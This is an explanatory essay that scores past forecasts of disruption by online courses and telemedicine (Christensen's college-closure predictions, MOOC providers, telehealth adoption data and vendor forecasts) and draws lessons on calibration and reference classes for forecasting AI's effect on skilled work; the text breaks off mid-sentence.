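# Past disruption forecasts for online courses and telemedicine, and what they teach forecasters of AI's impact

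## Forecasts of disruption and how they can be scored

In 2013, Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen said in an interview that in fifteen years "maybe half of the universities will be in bankruptcy", as Hill reported in *Christensen Scorecard* (2019). By the 2022–23 academic year, with six of the fifteen years left, 726 of the country's 4,724 degree-granting institutions (about 15%) had closed, according to the Cato Institute's *What to Make of the Wave of College Closures*.

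Many people in the 2000s and 2010s forecast that online courses would empty campuses or that telemedicine would move much of medical care from the clinic to the screen. Enough years have passed to compare both sets of forecasts with data on enrolments, closures, visits and jobs. The comparison can also help people who forecast AI's effects on skilled work, because they too have to reason from the fact that a technology works to how it will change an industry.

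A MOOC, or massive open online course, is a course that anyone on the internet can join, usually free at first, with recorded lectures and software that marks the exercises. Dave Cormier coined the name in 2008 for a course that George Siemens and Stephen Downes opened to the public at the University of Manitoba. The format became famous in the autumn of 2011, when some 160,000 people signed up for an artificial intelligence course taught by Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig at Stanford. The best-known providers, Udacity, Coursera and edX, all opened in 2012. MOOCs are only one part of online learning. Universities had sold online courses with fees, credits and a teacher since the 1990s, and Christensen's forecasts began with those.

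Telemedicine, or telehealth, is medical care at a distance. *Patient-Facing Telehealth*, Kane's 2025 study for the American Medical Association (AMA), counts video and telephone appointments, sending stored images such as X-rays, and remotely monitoring readings such as blood sugar. The practice is half a century older than the MOOC, since psychiatrists in Nebraska treated patients over closed-circuit television in 1959. Sixty years later, telemedicine still made up less than 1% of visits in the records of one large US software vendor.

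### Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation

Most of the forecasts rest on a theory that Christensen built in the 1990s from the history of disk drives. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) sets out its mature form. Established firms, or incumbents, keep improving their product on the measures that matter most to their best customers, who pay the highest margins. Christensen called these improvements sustaining innovations. In time the product becomes better than many ordinary customers need. An entrant then offers something worse by the usual measures but cheaper, simpler or more convenient. Its first buyers come either from the bottom of the market, as they did for discount shops, or from people who had been going without, whom Christensen called non-consumers. *Disrupting Class got the numbers wrong but the theory right* (Watson, 2019) gives the example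 of a rural high school with no teacher for Advanced Placement classes, which are university-level courses. Without the online version, its pupils could not take these classes.

The incumbents have sound reasons to leave the entrant alone. Their customers do not want the inferior product, its margins are thin, and their managers prefer to fund products for big markets with known buyers. The entrant improves each year and moves up the market in search of better margins, while the incumbents retreat towards their most demanding customers, who are the most profitable. Finally, the mainstream customers switch to the entrant and the incumbents fail, unless they have set up a separate unit that is free to run the new business in its own way.

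In *Disrupting College* (2011), Christensen, Horn and colleagues argued that transformation needs a new business model as well as a new technology, because an organisation that fits the technology into its old model simply absorbs it. They thought online universities had such a model, since they taught without doing research and offered programmes that led straight to careers. Christensen and Horn made the same case in Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen and Michael Horn discuss the crisis in U.S. higher education* (2011), where they said that online universities served people whom ordinary colleges had overlooked, and that most traditional universities treated the newcomers as a sideshow. For medicine, *Disruptive Innovation*, a page on Christensen's website, lists clinics in shops as the disruptors of the traditional doctor's office.

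In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined how often events follow this path by asking experts about 77 cases that Christensen and Michael Raynor had used as examples in their books. They asked whether the incumbents had been making sustaining improvements, had overshot what customers needed, had been able to respond, and had floundered. Only seven cases (9%) showed all four. Overshoot was missing most often, in 78% of cases, and in 38% the incumbents did not flounder. Law schools were among the exceptions. Physical and online schools continued to serve different markets, partly because the American Bar Association limits the hours of online teaching an accredited school may offer.

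The theory has done better in some tests of prediction. Christensen and colleagues report that their 2004 forecasts for six industries matched the later outcome in four. Raynor used the business plans of 48 Intel ventures to predict which had survived, without knowing their outcomes, and did better than chance would explain. But about nine in ten of those ventures failed, and survival is a modest thing to predict. Forecasting disruption for universities or doctors also requires estimating how much of the sector will be displaced and by when, and the theory's sequence of events has no timescale. Watson concluded that in schools, entrants did begin with unserved students and districts were as slow to innovate as Christensen expected, but the entrants never took over the market.

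### Capability, adoption, substitution, displacement

People use "disruption" to mean four different things, and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another. A video appointment, for example, can be a disruption in one sense but not in another.

Capability is what a technology can do when people use it well. A rough guide to what video care can do is the list of services that Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, lets doctors bill as telehealth. Kane calculated that these services made up 52.7% of Medicare's spending on physicians' services in 2024, and 88.0% for primary care doctors. The list somewhat overstates capability, since it includes emergency department visits, which hardly any doctor conducts remotely.

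Adoption is how much people use the technology. Physicians billed 3.7% of eligible spending as telehealth, while psychiatrists billed just under a third.

Substitution means that the new service replaces the old one instead of adding to it. James Lee and colleagues at the University of Michigan looked for it in Medicare claims from January 2019 to June 2024, which covered 538.8 million outpatient visits (HealthDay, *Telehealth Has Not Driven Up Total Health Care Visits*). If video appointments had been additional, total visits should have risen. They held steady or fell, although telehealth had reached 44% of behavioural health visits and 9% of primary care visits (University of Michigan, *With telehealth coverage on the brink*). Lee and colleagues concluded that telehealth had largely replaced in-person visits. However, Medical Economics (2026) noted that a shortage of clinicians may explain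 part of the decline. If totals would have fallen further without video, some of the video visits were additional.

Displacement is the loss of jobs or the closure of institutions that follows from substitution. It can fail to occur even when every earlier step in the forecast has happened. A video appointment takes about as much of a doctor's time as an office appointment, so a health system could move half its visits to video and still need the same number of doctors. One recorded lecture, however, can serve any number of students, so a forecaster should not assume that the two technologies will have the same effect on jobs.

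### Counting users and counting activity

Adoption is commonly measured either by how many providers use a technology or by how much of their work they do with it, and the two measures can differ by a factor of ten. In the AMA's 2024 survey of 5,000 physicians, Kane found that 71.4% were in practices that used telehealth. For roughly the same period, Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues (2026) found in *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized* that telehealth made up about 6% of 411 million primary care visits recorded by health systems that use Epic's software.

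Both numbers are sound. The AMA asks whether a physician's practice uses telehealth, so it counts physicians who have never held a video appointment if a colleague has. The AMA figure also covers every specialty, while the 6% covers only primary care, but the gap is wider when both figures are for primary care. *Telemedicine Use Among Office-based Physicians in 2021 and 2024* (Myrick, Mahar and Ward, 2026) reports a federal survey that also asked about the practice, and puts the share at 86.2% among office-based primary care physicians. The share is much lower when surveys ask about the physician's own week. Kane reports that 57.8% of primary care physicians had held a video visit in the previous week, and that only around 9% had held more than a fifth of their visits by video.

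Suppose every doctor sees eighty patients a week, one of them by video. Then all doctors use video, but it accounts for only 1.25% of visits.

The two measures also move differently over time. Between 2020 and 2024 the share of physicians in practices with telehealth slipped from 79.0% to 71.4%. Telehealth's share of visits, in the vendor records that Kane cites, fell by about four fifths, from 31.2% in the second quarter of 2020 to 5.8% in the third quarter of 2023. The first measure alone would give the false impression that telemedicine kept nearly all its pandemic gains. Overall averages also hide differences between specialties. Psychiatrists averaged more than 20 video visits a week, while no other broad group of specialties averaged as many as six.

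The education forecasts mix the same two measures. *Disrupting Class* (2008), by Christensen, Horn and Curtis Johnson, predicted that online courses would make up more than half of high school course *enrolments* by 2019 (reported in Trotter 2008, *Disruptive Innovation*). Three years later, *Disrupting College* projected that half of all college *students* would take at least one online course in 2014, up from nearly 30% in 2009. The college forecast is much easier to meet, because a student who takes one online course out of eight counts in full. The share of activity, here enrolments, is the measure that matters for questions about revenue, staffing and closures.

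### What makes a forecast scoreable

Anyone with the data can score a forecast that names a quantity, a threshold and a date. The high school forecast named all three, and THE Journal's *Half of High School Classes Could Be Online by 2019* (2008) also gives its baseline, about 1% of courses in 2007, and an interim mark of 10% within six years. It still proved hard to score because, as Horn (2019) explained in *Hype, Hope and Humblepie for Predictions About Digital Learning*, researchers had stopped collecting the underlying data in 2007. Horn turned instead to a survey in which 35% of teachers used educational technology daily and another 23% on most days, but said this hardly confirmed the prediction. In *Has online learning really disrupted K–12 education in the US?*, Arnett (2020) was less careful, judging the forecast "on target" because 65% of teachers in a survey used digital tools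 every day. He granted that conventional classroom teaching remained largely intact, and Watson called the forecast a miss.

Watson's argument is stronger. A teacher who assigns an exercise on a laptop has not moved the course online, and Arnett's proxy counts users, whereas the forecast was about the share of courses. But without a data series, nobody can say how far off the forecast was.

The closure forecast has the opposite problem, because data is plentiful but the forecast's terms have changed. Horn and Christensen wrote that the bottom 25% of institutions would disappear or merge within 10 to 15 years, while Christensen sometimes told audiences that it might be half. Horn later extended the period to 20 years and suggested that major restructurings should also count. He describes these changes in the Christensen Institute's *Will 25 percent of colleges consolidate?*. Counts of closures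 also vary. Cato's figure is 15%, while LISTedTECH, a firm that tracks colleges' technology, finds that 24.9% of universities have closed since 2013. Depending on the threshold and the count used, the forecast is either nearly fulfilled or less than halfway there.

Even a forecast with perfect terms says nothing about calibration unless it carries a probability. Calibration, strictly, is agreement between stated confidence and how often forecasts come true: of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. In symbols, for every stated probability *p*,

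P(event happens | forecaster states *p*) = *p*

A calibration curve groups many forecasts by their stated probability and plots that probability against how often the predicted events happened. Most forecasts about online courses and telemedicine used words such as "will", "we project" or "maybe" and gave no probability, so they can't be used to draw one. Christensen's wording, for example, doesn't show how likely he thought it was that half of all universities would go bankrupt. If he privately gave it a 20% chance, a miss would be the most likely result and wouldn't count against him, but if he gave it 95%, a miss would be a serious error.

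A forecaster can take a starting estimate from this record by using it as a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble a new one. In this method, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s, the forecaster first asks how those cases turned out and only then adjusts for what is special about the new case. Many of the forecasts in this record came from the same few people reasoning from the same theory, so their errors are correlated, and a dozen of them carry much less information than a dozen independent ones. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of class. A forecaster who starts from King and Baatartogtokh's 77 cases would put the chance that incumbents flounder at 62% and the chance of the whole sequence Christensen described at 9%. Both figures are probably too high for a technology whose outcome is still unknown, since Christensen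 and Raynor chose those cases because they already looked like disruptions.

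## What was predicted for online courses and what happened

Most of the famous forecasts about MOOCs date from 2012 and 2013, when the big providers were new and nobody knew how their students would behave. Christensen's forecasts about colleges were based as much on the cost of running a campus as on technology, but commentators soon conflated them with the MOOC forecasts. Most of the MOOC forecasts can't be scored because they lack a quantity or a date. The deadlines for the rest have either passed or are still to come.

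### The MOOC forecasts

Thrun said in 2012 that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education, and that Udacity, the company he had just started, might be one of them. That puts the deadline at about 2062, although *MOOCs at 10*, a retrospective by the Canadian consultancy Higher Education Strategy Associates, gives it as 2060. The forecast is still open, but it is far from coming true. The United States alone has about 3,800 colleges that grant degrees, so even if all ten remaining institutions were American, 99.7% of those colleges would have to close.

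A year later, in EdSurge's *Udacity's Sebastian Thrun On the Future of Education* (2013), Thrun expected education to be as "short and sweet" as Twitter in another fifty years, a forecast nobody can score. In the same interview he admitted that he had never finished a MOOC. He also said that students resisted Udacity's badges more than employers did, and that it seemed important to them to stay within the existing system of credits, which was early evidence against his own forecast.

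In 2012 John Hennessy, then president of Stanford, told the New Yorker that a "tsunami" was coming. His other statements were more guarded. Watters, in *Unbundling and Unmooring*, quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal, "I can't tell you exactly how it's going to break". Jaschik (2015), in *Stanford president John L. Hennessy considers future of HE*, points out that Hennessy never based the prediction on MOOCs alone. Higher Ed Dive reported that he said in 2014 that MOOCs would not become a mainstay of private education, though he still expected online technology to matter a great deal. As a forecast about online education in general, his prediction looks fairly good, since online study did grow, but he didn't say how much it would grow or when.

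Daphne Koller, who had just co-founded Coursera, used the same image in May 2012. The education blog Apt. 11D (2012) quotes her as saying, "You can be crushed or you can surf." Coursera's business was helping universities offer online courses. Thrun also had a company to promote, so two of the most quoted forecasters of 2012 had a commercial interest in online courses.

In *Napster, Udacity, and the Academy* (2012), Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University, compared the MOOC with the MP3 file and Udacity with Napster, the file-sharing service that record companies sued out of business. He expected universities to "screw this up as badly as the music people did", in a passage that Times Higher Education's *THE Scholarly Web* (2013) reprinted. But music changed even though Napster failed, so neither Udacity's success nor its failure would disprove the comparison. Holbo (2013), in *Shirky,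 Udacity and the University*, called such prophecies "bet-hedging", which he found both sensible and frustrating.

Don Tapscott, a Canadian business author, gave an exact date, declaring that the university "as we know it" had ended in the third week of January 2013. Higher Education Strategy Associates notes that he sat in on a seminar about MOOCs at Davos that week. Taken literally, the claim was false when he made it, and "as we know it" is too vague to score any other way. That March, Michael Barber, chief education adviser at the education company Pearson, and two colleagues published *An Avalanche Is Coming* with a British think tank. They predicted an avalanche without giving a number or a deadline, as Hennessy had with his tsunami.

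A 2013 article in the magazine The American Interest predicted that half of America's roughly 4,500 colleges would cease to exist "in fifty years, if not much sooner", and that Harvard would enrol ten million students within ten years. The deadline for the first prediction is 2063. The deadline for the second passed in 2023, when Harvard still had some tens of thousands of students.

### Christensen's versions

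Christensen's forecast exists in at least seven versions, and people who disagree about whether it came true are often scoring different ones.

| When | Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, according to later writers | Half of US colleges bankrupt in 10 to 15 years | 2021 to 2026 | Expires with the year |
| December 2012 | "Wholesale bankruptcies" among standard universities within a decade | 2022 | Expired |
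| February 2013 | "Maybe half" of universities in bankruptcy in 15 years, including state schools | 2028 | Open |
| July 2013 | Hundreds of universities in bankruptcy in ten years | 2023 | Expired |
| November 2013, with Horn | Bottom 25% of every tier gone or merged in 10 to 15 years | 2023 to 2028 | Open |
| May 2014 | Half of universities liquidated or bankrupt in 10 to 15 years | 2024 to 2029 | Open |
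| 2017 | Half bankrupt or closed within a decade, perhaps in nine years | 2026 or 2027 | Nine-year version expired |

The first version may be misdated. *Are More Colleges Closing?* (Muehlenbeck and Pineda, 2019) and *Don't Expect a Wave of Private Nonprofit College Closures* (Kelchen, 2018) both date it to 2011, but the remarks that journalists recorded at the time contain no number. In August 2011, Christensen expected things to get bad for traditional universities "a lot sooner than most people think" (*HBS professor Clayton Christensen questions the future of higher education*, Harvard Magazine). He said in an interview that most core institutions would run into "significant challenges" (Cunnane, 2012, *Stormy waters ahead as 'disruptive forces' sweep the old guard*). People usually trace the forecast to *The Innovative University*, his 2011 book with Henry Eyring, but the timetable is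 not in the book, according to Newton's *Ten Years In, We Are Still Nowhere Close To Massive College Closures*. The earliest wording that Hill transcribed from video is from 2013.

Christensen's reasons also varied from one version to the next. In July 2013, in EDUCAUSE Review's *Clayton Christensen*, he gave a price war as the cause, arguing that an online university could cut its prices by 60% and still make money, while a 10% cut would bankrupt most traditional ones. In a 2014 speech at Colgate University, he named online learning as the main cause because it let newcomers at the bottom of the market "take over the giants" (eCampus News, *Clayton Christensen argues that theory of disruptive innovation could have solutions*). When an interviewer asked in 2017 whether he still believed that half of universities would be bankrupt or closed within a decade, he said yes and added, "I might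 bet that it takes nine years rather than 10".

An American college that files for bankruptcy loses access to federal student aid, so a failing college nearly always closes or merges instead. Scoring forecasts of college bankruptcies sensibly therefore requires reading "bankrupt" as "failed".

Christensen and Horn conceded in a 2019 column, excerpted by Legal Insurrection, that they had "played with those predictions over time". They called the 50% figure the more casual one, so the 25% version is the fairest test of what they believed. It is also the only version they wrote jointly that has a threshold and a deadline.

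Several people offered to bet against the larger forecast of college failures. The economist Bryan Caplan responded to the "wholesale bankruptcies" forecast by offering even odds that at least 190 of the top 200 national universities would still be in business on 1 January 2023 (Bet On It, *"Wholesale Bankruptcies" in Higher Education*). In 2019 Mark Zupan, president of Alfred University in New York, proposed a million-dollar wager, which he would pay if half of all traditional universities had failed or merged by 2030 (Econlib, 2019). When Newton asked him about it in 2023, Zupan said he had never had a reply (*That $1 Million Wager On The Future Of Colleges And Universities*).

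### Counting the closures

NCES, the statistics office of the US Department of Education, counted 4,726 degree-granting colleges in 2012–13, the most in a series that begins in 1949. The total was 3,896 ten years later and about 3,800 in 2024–25, according to Education Research Report (2025), which reposted the official release. That is a fall of about 20% in twelve years. Since 2022–23 the total has fallen by roughly 50 colleges a year. At that pace it will be near 3,600 in 2028–29, or 24% below the peak. Christensen and Horn forecast a 25% fall.

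These are net figures, so new colleges offset some of the losses, which include mergers and colleges that lost their eligibility for federal aid. LISTedTECH instead counts departures, including those of two-year colleges. It found that 1,412 of 5,352 institutions (26.4%) were gone since 2013, so by that count the 25% forecast has already come true.

The 50% forecast is out of reach. Half of 4,726 is 2,363, so over 1,400 more colleges would have to disappear by 2028. The breakdown by sector makes that very hard to believe, although LISTedTECH drew a trend line through twelve years of closures and suggested that half might still be gone on Christensen's original schedule.

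| Sector | 2012–13 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 1,451 | 683 | −53% |
| Private nonprofit | 1,652 | 1,614 | −2.3% |
| Public | 1,623 | 1,599 | −1.5% |
| All | 4,726 | 3,896 | −17.6% |

For-profit colleges account for 768 (93%) of the 830 institutions lost over the ten years, and public and nonprofit colleges account for the other 62. Even if every remaining for-profit closed, about 850 public and nonprofit colleges would also have to close to bring the total down to half its 2012–13 level.

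Most of the decline reversed an earlier boom in for-profit colleges. Their number more than doubled from 672 in 1998–99 to 1,451 in 2012–13, and has since returned to about where it started. Kelchen, Ritter and Webber (2025) report in *Colleges Are Closing. Who Might Be Next?* that for-profit revenue tripled from $15 billion in 2002 to $46 billion in 2011, then dropped to about $20 billion by 2018 as students left, regulators tightened the rules and some of the large chains collapsed. For-profit colleges get over 90% of their revenue from tuition, against 37% at private nonprofits, so they had little other income when students left. Hill notes that the collapse of a chain such as Corinthian or ITT removes dozens of institutions from the count at once, while the closure of a small New England college removes one.

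MOOCs had nothing to do with this. Competition from other online courses may have played a part, since some students who would once have enrolled at the University of Phoenix probably chose a public or nonprofit university's online programme instead. Christensen and Eyring had expected nearly the opposite. Newton quotes their book, *The Innovative University*, as saying that current trends favoured online educators, "particularly the for-profit ones". They thought the schools most at risk were the more than 700 public and nonprofit universities that grant graduate degrees but fall outside the research elite. They praised DeVry University, which had more than 90,000 students at the time and about 17,000 by 2021.

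### Horn's defence

Horn (2018) answered the critics in *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?*, and parts of his answer hold up. He argued that the forecast had never rested on technology alone. Traditional colleges had a broken business model, with costs that rose every year and tuition discounts averaging 49.9% for new full-time students. The number of 18-year-olds was also about to fall, and online learning would add to the colleges' problems. He maintained that the forecast was "directionally correct".

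Nonprofit closures did rise, as predicted, though the numbers were small. Muehlenbeck and Pineda count an average of 5.6 a year in the first half of the 2010s and 10.6 a year from 2015 to 2019. They thought this unremarkable, because the figure for 1991 to 1997 was 10.8. Kelchen and colleagues report more than four dozen nonprofit closures between 2022 and 2024, or about 16 a year, and the causes they give are largely the ones Horn named: too few students, rising costs and heavy discounting. The rate has roughly tripled in a decade, though the sources count closures somewhat differently. Moody's, the credit rating agency Horn relied on, had expected it to triple by 2017.

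Even at the tripled rate of 16 closures a year, the country would need about 26 years to lose a quarter of the nonprofit colleges it had in 2012–13. Horn calculated that if closures tripled, mergers doubled, and both rates then held steady for 15 years, only 13% of four-year public and nonprofit colleges would disappear. To reach a quarter, he pointed to 738 colleges with fewer than 1,000 students and at least three risk factors, such as a small endowment. If all of them failed, losses would exceed the forecast by nearly 200 colleges.

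Colleges like these have looked doomed for a long time, but most have survived. Kelchen describes a study by Melissa Tarrant and colleagues that traced 491 small, unselective private colleges that researchers had listed in 1972. Four decades later, 80 had closed and 354 were still independent nonprofits. Even if the other 57 all count as failures, 28% of the colleges in this most fragile part of the sector failed in about forty years. Horn and Christensen expected a similar share of every tier to fail in 10 to 15 years.

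The fall in the number of 18-year-olds is unlikely to close the gap by 2028. Kelchen and colleagues simulated a 15% loss of students spread over five years and estimated 4.6 extra closures a year. In their worst case, where the whole loss comes at once, up to 80 extra colleges could close in one year. They think these estimates are probably low, because a college with tenured staff and buildings can't cut its costs in proportion to its enrolment.

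Horn also wrote that he and Christensen never called for-profit universities inherently disruptive or likely to succeed. That claim fits their 2013 article, in which they complained that easy federal money encouraged for-profits to recruit indiscriminately. Horn's favourite disruptors were Western Governors University and Southern New Hampshire University, both nonprofits. The claim is harder to reconcile with the book, or with the Colgate speech, in which Christensen included for-profits among the newcomers already disrupting established universities.

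The 25% forecast may end up within a point or two of the official total and still be mostly wrong. The total would have fallen by about as much without MOOCs, so it is very weak evidence for the theory behind the forecast. The breakdown by sector is much better evidence. The theory implied that traditional colleges would shrink as online newcomers took their students, but hundreds of the commercial newcomers closed and hardly any traditional colleges did. A forecaster who checked only the total would gain confidence in the theory, even though the breakdown by sector counts against it.

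### Where online study grew

Most campuses survived, but teaching on them changed a great deal. In autumn 2012, 26.1% of US college students took at least one online course. The share rose to about 37% in 2019, peaked during the pandemic, and was 54.8% in 2024, according to On EdTech, Hill's newsletter. Total enrolment also fell by about a million between 2012 and 2024, so the number of students taking no online courses dropped from about 15.3 million to 8.9 million.

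*Disrupting College* projected that half of all students would take an online course in 2014. In 2019 the share was 37%. It had been rising by about 1.6 percentage points a year, a pace that would have brought it to half in about 2027. The pandemic brought it there sooner, but still at least six years late. This projection was more accurate than the authors' forecast of closures, though it was also easier to get right.

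The share of students who take all their courses online is a stricter measure of how far online study has replaced campus study. In 2024 it was 26.5% overall, 40.5% among graduate students and 23.8% among undergraduates.

Most fully online students enrolled with colleges that already existed. NCES counted 4.98 million fully online students in autumn 2023, of whom 3.15 million (63%) were at public institutions, 1.16 million at private nonprofits and 0.67 million at for-profits. More than four in five of those at public colleges lived in the same state as the college, although the technology would have let them choose one across the country.

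Private nonprofits look more like what the forecasters predicted. Nearly two-thirds of their fully online students lived in a different state from the college, so there is a national market, and Horn's two favourites, Western Governors and Southern New Hampshire, compete in it. But that market has 740,000 students, about 4% of US enrolment, and is far from the handful of global providers that Thrun imagined.

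Young people kept enrolling in four-year colleges, though they had seemed the students MOOC companies were most likely to lure away. In 2011 Caplan made a bet with the economist David Henderson, who expected enrollment to fall, partly because students would find other ways of getting a credential. Caplan would win if the share of 18- to 24-year-olds enrolled in four-year institutions fell by no more than a tenth in ten years, from 29.6% in 2009. By 2019 it had risen to 30.4%. "I lost and I lost spectacularly", Henderson (2022) wrote in *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*. The measure does not separate online students from those on campus, so it can't show how they studied.

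Adults did leave college, but most didn't leave for MOOCs. Kelchen and colleagues report that the number of college students aged 25 or over has fallen by nearly half since 2008. On Christensen's account, these adults should have been the first customers for a cheaper and more convenient kind of college. Online programmes recruited many of them, but total adult enrolment still fell.

### What became of Udacity, Coursera and edX

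The three companies were small next to the sector they were supposed to replace. By the end of 2012, investors had put $15 million into Udacity and $16 million into Coursera, which Caplan called laughable sums. US colleges spend about $700 billion a year.

Udacity was the first to give up on universities. Its trial with San José State University failed so badly that Fortune (2014) compared it to organ rejection. By April 2014 the company had turned to training for employers. It built courses with technology firms, including a data science class that Facebook had been teaching its own engineers. The course material was free, but Udacity charged for mentors. Higher Education Strategy Associates attributes the retreat to the fact that only about 5% of people who signed up for a MOOC finished it, and those who did showed little interest in turning it into university credit. Thrun conceded that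 the product was poor. In 2024 the consulting firm Accenture agreed to buy Udacity as part of its own training business.

Coursera kept its university partners but moved from publishing their courses for free to selling bundles of courses and then full master's degrees. By 2021, when it listed on the New York Stock Exchange, it was in effect a marketplace where universities competed for students, and it took a share of the fees. In December 2025 it agreed to merge with Udemy, another large online course company, which mainly sells practical courses by independent instructors. The merged company would mainly teach job skills to working adults.

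edX had the strongest backing, since Harvard and MIT founded it as a nonprofit, but it lost money for years. In 2021 they sold it for $800 million to 2U, a company that builds and markets online degrees for universities in return for part of the tuition. Higher Education Strategy Associates saw the sale as a sign that MOOC platforms and companies like 2U were becoming the same business, one that might in time stand to universities roughly as textbook publishers do. They thought that an important niche, particularly in professional education, and a long way from what the enthusiasts had promised. The purchase left 2U with heavy debts. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2024 and emerged that September as a private company, with its former lenders as the owners.

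## What was predicted for telemedicine and what happened

In April 1924, three years before the first experimental television transmission, the cover of the American magazine *Radio News* showed a "radio doctor" who could see and talk to a patient at a distance. The cover hardly counts as a forecast of telemedicine, because the accompanying story was odd fiction and barely concerned the doctor, according to the University of Melbourne's *From science fiction to telemedicine*.

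The first forecast with a date came ten months later. Hugo Gernsback, a radio pioneer and publisher, wrote in Science and Invention that "fifty years hence" doctors would be too busy to visit their patients. They would watch patients on a screen from the office and touch them with the "teledactyl", a pair of remote-controlled arms that passed any resistance back to the doctor's hands. Smithsonian magazine's *Telemedicine Predicted in 1925* (2012) adds that Gernsback had sold radio sets and parts for years, so he had a commercial interest in the technology.

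### The early programmes

By 1975 doctors in a few places were seeing patients on screens, though nobody had a teledactyl. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution and Current Applications of Telemedicine* (1996) lists the main projects. From 1964 a television link let specialists at the University of Nebraska examine patients at a state hospital 112 miles away. In 1968 Massachusetts General Hospital added a microwave link to its nurse-staffed medical station at Boston's Logan Airport to carry television pictures, heart traces and stethoscope sounds. In 1972 Mount Sinai in New York used cable television to support nurse practitioners at a children's clinic. NASA, the Indian Health Service and the aerospace company Lockheed tested satellite links for treating astronauts and the residents of an isolated reservation.

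Perednia and Allen found in 1995 that only one of the formal telemedicine programmes begun before 1986 was still running. The equipment had mostly worked, but the programmes depended on outside grants and closed when the grants ended. High transmission costs also contributed to the loss of interest in the early and mid-1980s, according to a review cited by the Institute of Medicine.

The surviving programme, at Memorial University of Newfoundland, began in 1977 with a three-month trial of one-way television and two-way sound. The team found television valuable but concluded that telephone calls, videotapes and printed material could do much of the same work for less money. Most of the university's later telemedicine work used no video.

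Interest revived around 1990 as transmission became cheaper. The number of programmes with interactive television roughly doubled every year until 1995, when it reached 50. These programmes saw only a little over 2,000 patients across the United States and Canada in 1993, not counting radiology. A forecaster who counted only programmes would have seen a boom and missed how few patients used them. In *City of Bits* (1994), William Mitchell of MIT wrote that telemedicine was reducing the need to gather patients around specialised facilities. Elon University includes the passage in a collection of predictions.

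The University of Michigan's medical school was just as hopeful in mid-1999, when the first issue of its magazine gave ten pages to telemedicine. About three years into the pandemic, Gavin looked back at that issue in *Realizing a (delayed) promise* and judged that telemedicine's promise had gone "mostly unfulfilled" for 21 years. Gavin blames restrictive regulations and uncertainty. Over those years Americans got fast internet connections, smartphones and online access to their medical records, but better technology didn't end the delay. By the mid-2010s Rashid Bashshur, the university's first director of telemedicine, was fighting for money to keep any clinical programme running.

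Then, in spring 2020, the clinics switched to virtual care within weeks. When Gavin wrote, about 20% of the university's outpatient activity was virtual, a share that had held steady since 2021. That figure includes telephone calls and messages through the patient website, so it is much higher than the share for video appointments alone. As a forecast, the 1999 article was badly wrong about the following twenty years but looks fairly good over twenty-five.

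### Forecasts with numbers

In the 2010s forecasters began to make telemedicine predictions with numbers and dates, and nearly all of them sold something to the industry. IHS, Tractica and Parks Associates sold market research. Tractica's *Telehealth Video Consultation Sessions Reach 158 Million* (2015) is a press release for one of its reports. Williams (2014), in *Doctor Video Consultations Are On The Rise*, reported that Parks announced its forecast at its own conference, whose sponsors included the home security company ADT. Forrester, another research firm, offered interviews with its analysts when it sent out *US Virtual Care Visits To Soar To More Than 1 Billion* (2020).

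Deloitte and McKinsey are consulting firms with clients in health care. Deloitte made a forecast in *eVisits* (2014) and returned to the subject in *Video visits go viral* (2020). McKinsey's *Telehealth* (2021) updated an estimate the firm had made in May 2020. ScienceSoft, which published *30% of All US Medical Visits to Be Conducted via Telemedicine* (2025), builds software for health care providers. A firm that sells reports or software for a market has little reason to predict that the market will stay small, though this doesn't make its forecasts wrong.

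| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Target year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 2014 | 100 million e-visits worldwide, up to 75 million of them in North America | 2014 | No full count, but almost certainly far too high |
| IHS | January 2014 | Telehealth patients worldwide to rise from under 350,000 to 7 million | 2018 | Visit data can't score it |
| Parks Associates | September 2014 | Over 130 million video consultations between doctors and patients | 2018 | Too high by a factor of ten if it means the US |
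| Tractica | June 2015 | 158.4 million video consultations worldwide | 2020 | Probably exceeded, because of the pandemic |
| IHS | August 2015 | Nearly 27 million US video consultations | 2020 | Almost certainly exceeded, because of the pandemic |
| Forrester | April 2020 | Over 1 billion US virtual visits | 2020 | Too high, probably by a factor of six |
| McKinsey | May 2020 | Up to $250 billion of US care could become virtual | None | An estimate of potential; actual use is far lower |
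| Deloitte | Late 2020 | 5% of doctor visits worldwide by video | 2021 | About right for the US |
| ScienceSoft | 2025 | 25 to 30% of US visits | End of 2026 | Too high by a factor of four or more |

IHS's 2014 forecast of 7 million telehealth patients by 2018 was for the whole world, though some writers have taken it as a US figure. The report was titled *World Market for Telehealth*, according to Drug Store News' *Global telehealth market to boom by 2018*, and Fierce Healthcare's *Patients using telehealth services to hit 7 million by 2018* also gave the figure as worldwide. California Healthline's *7M Patients To Use Telehealth by 2018, Report Says* omitted the word "worldwide", which is probably how the confusion spread. IHS's revenue forecasts also suggest that the patient figure was global. It expected $4.5 billion worldwide in 2018, while AJMC's *Obamacare, Doctor Shortage to Spur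 $2 Billion Telehealth Market* reported a separate IHS forecast of $1.9 billion for the United States alone.

The meaning of "telehealth" matters even more than the territory in judging the forecast. *Telehealth's promising global future* (Analytics, 2012), co-written by IHS's own telehealth analyst, used the word mainly for monitoring the vital signs of chronically ill patients at home, and "telemedicine" for practising medicine by video. It put the number of telehealth patients worldwide at 200,000, which fits the forecast's starting figure of under 350,000 a year or two later. The forecast was therefore mostly about monitoring equipment, and comparing it with the number of video appointments can't show whether it was right.

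### Use before 2020

Michael Barnett of Harvard and colleagues published the best-known measurement from this period in JAMA in 2018. They counted 206 telehealth visits in 2005 and about 202,300 in 2017 in the claims of one large private insurer. Healthcare Dive reported that visits grew by 52% a year up to 2014 and by 261% a year from 2015 to 2017. But the 2017 rate was still only 6.57 visits per 1,000 members, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Use of telehealth rising slowly*. Deloitte's 2014 paper estimates that the average American makes 3.3 medical visits a year, or 3,300 per 1,000 people, so telehealth made up about one visit in 500.

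A forecaster who looked only at the growth rate would have gone badly wrong. Growth of 261% a year means that visits multiply by 3.61 each year. Five more years of it would have given

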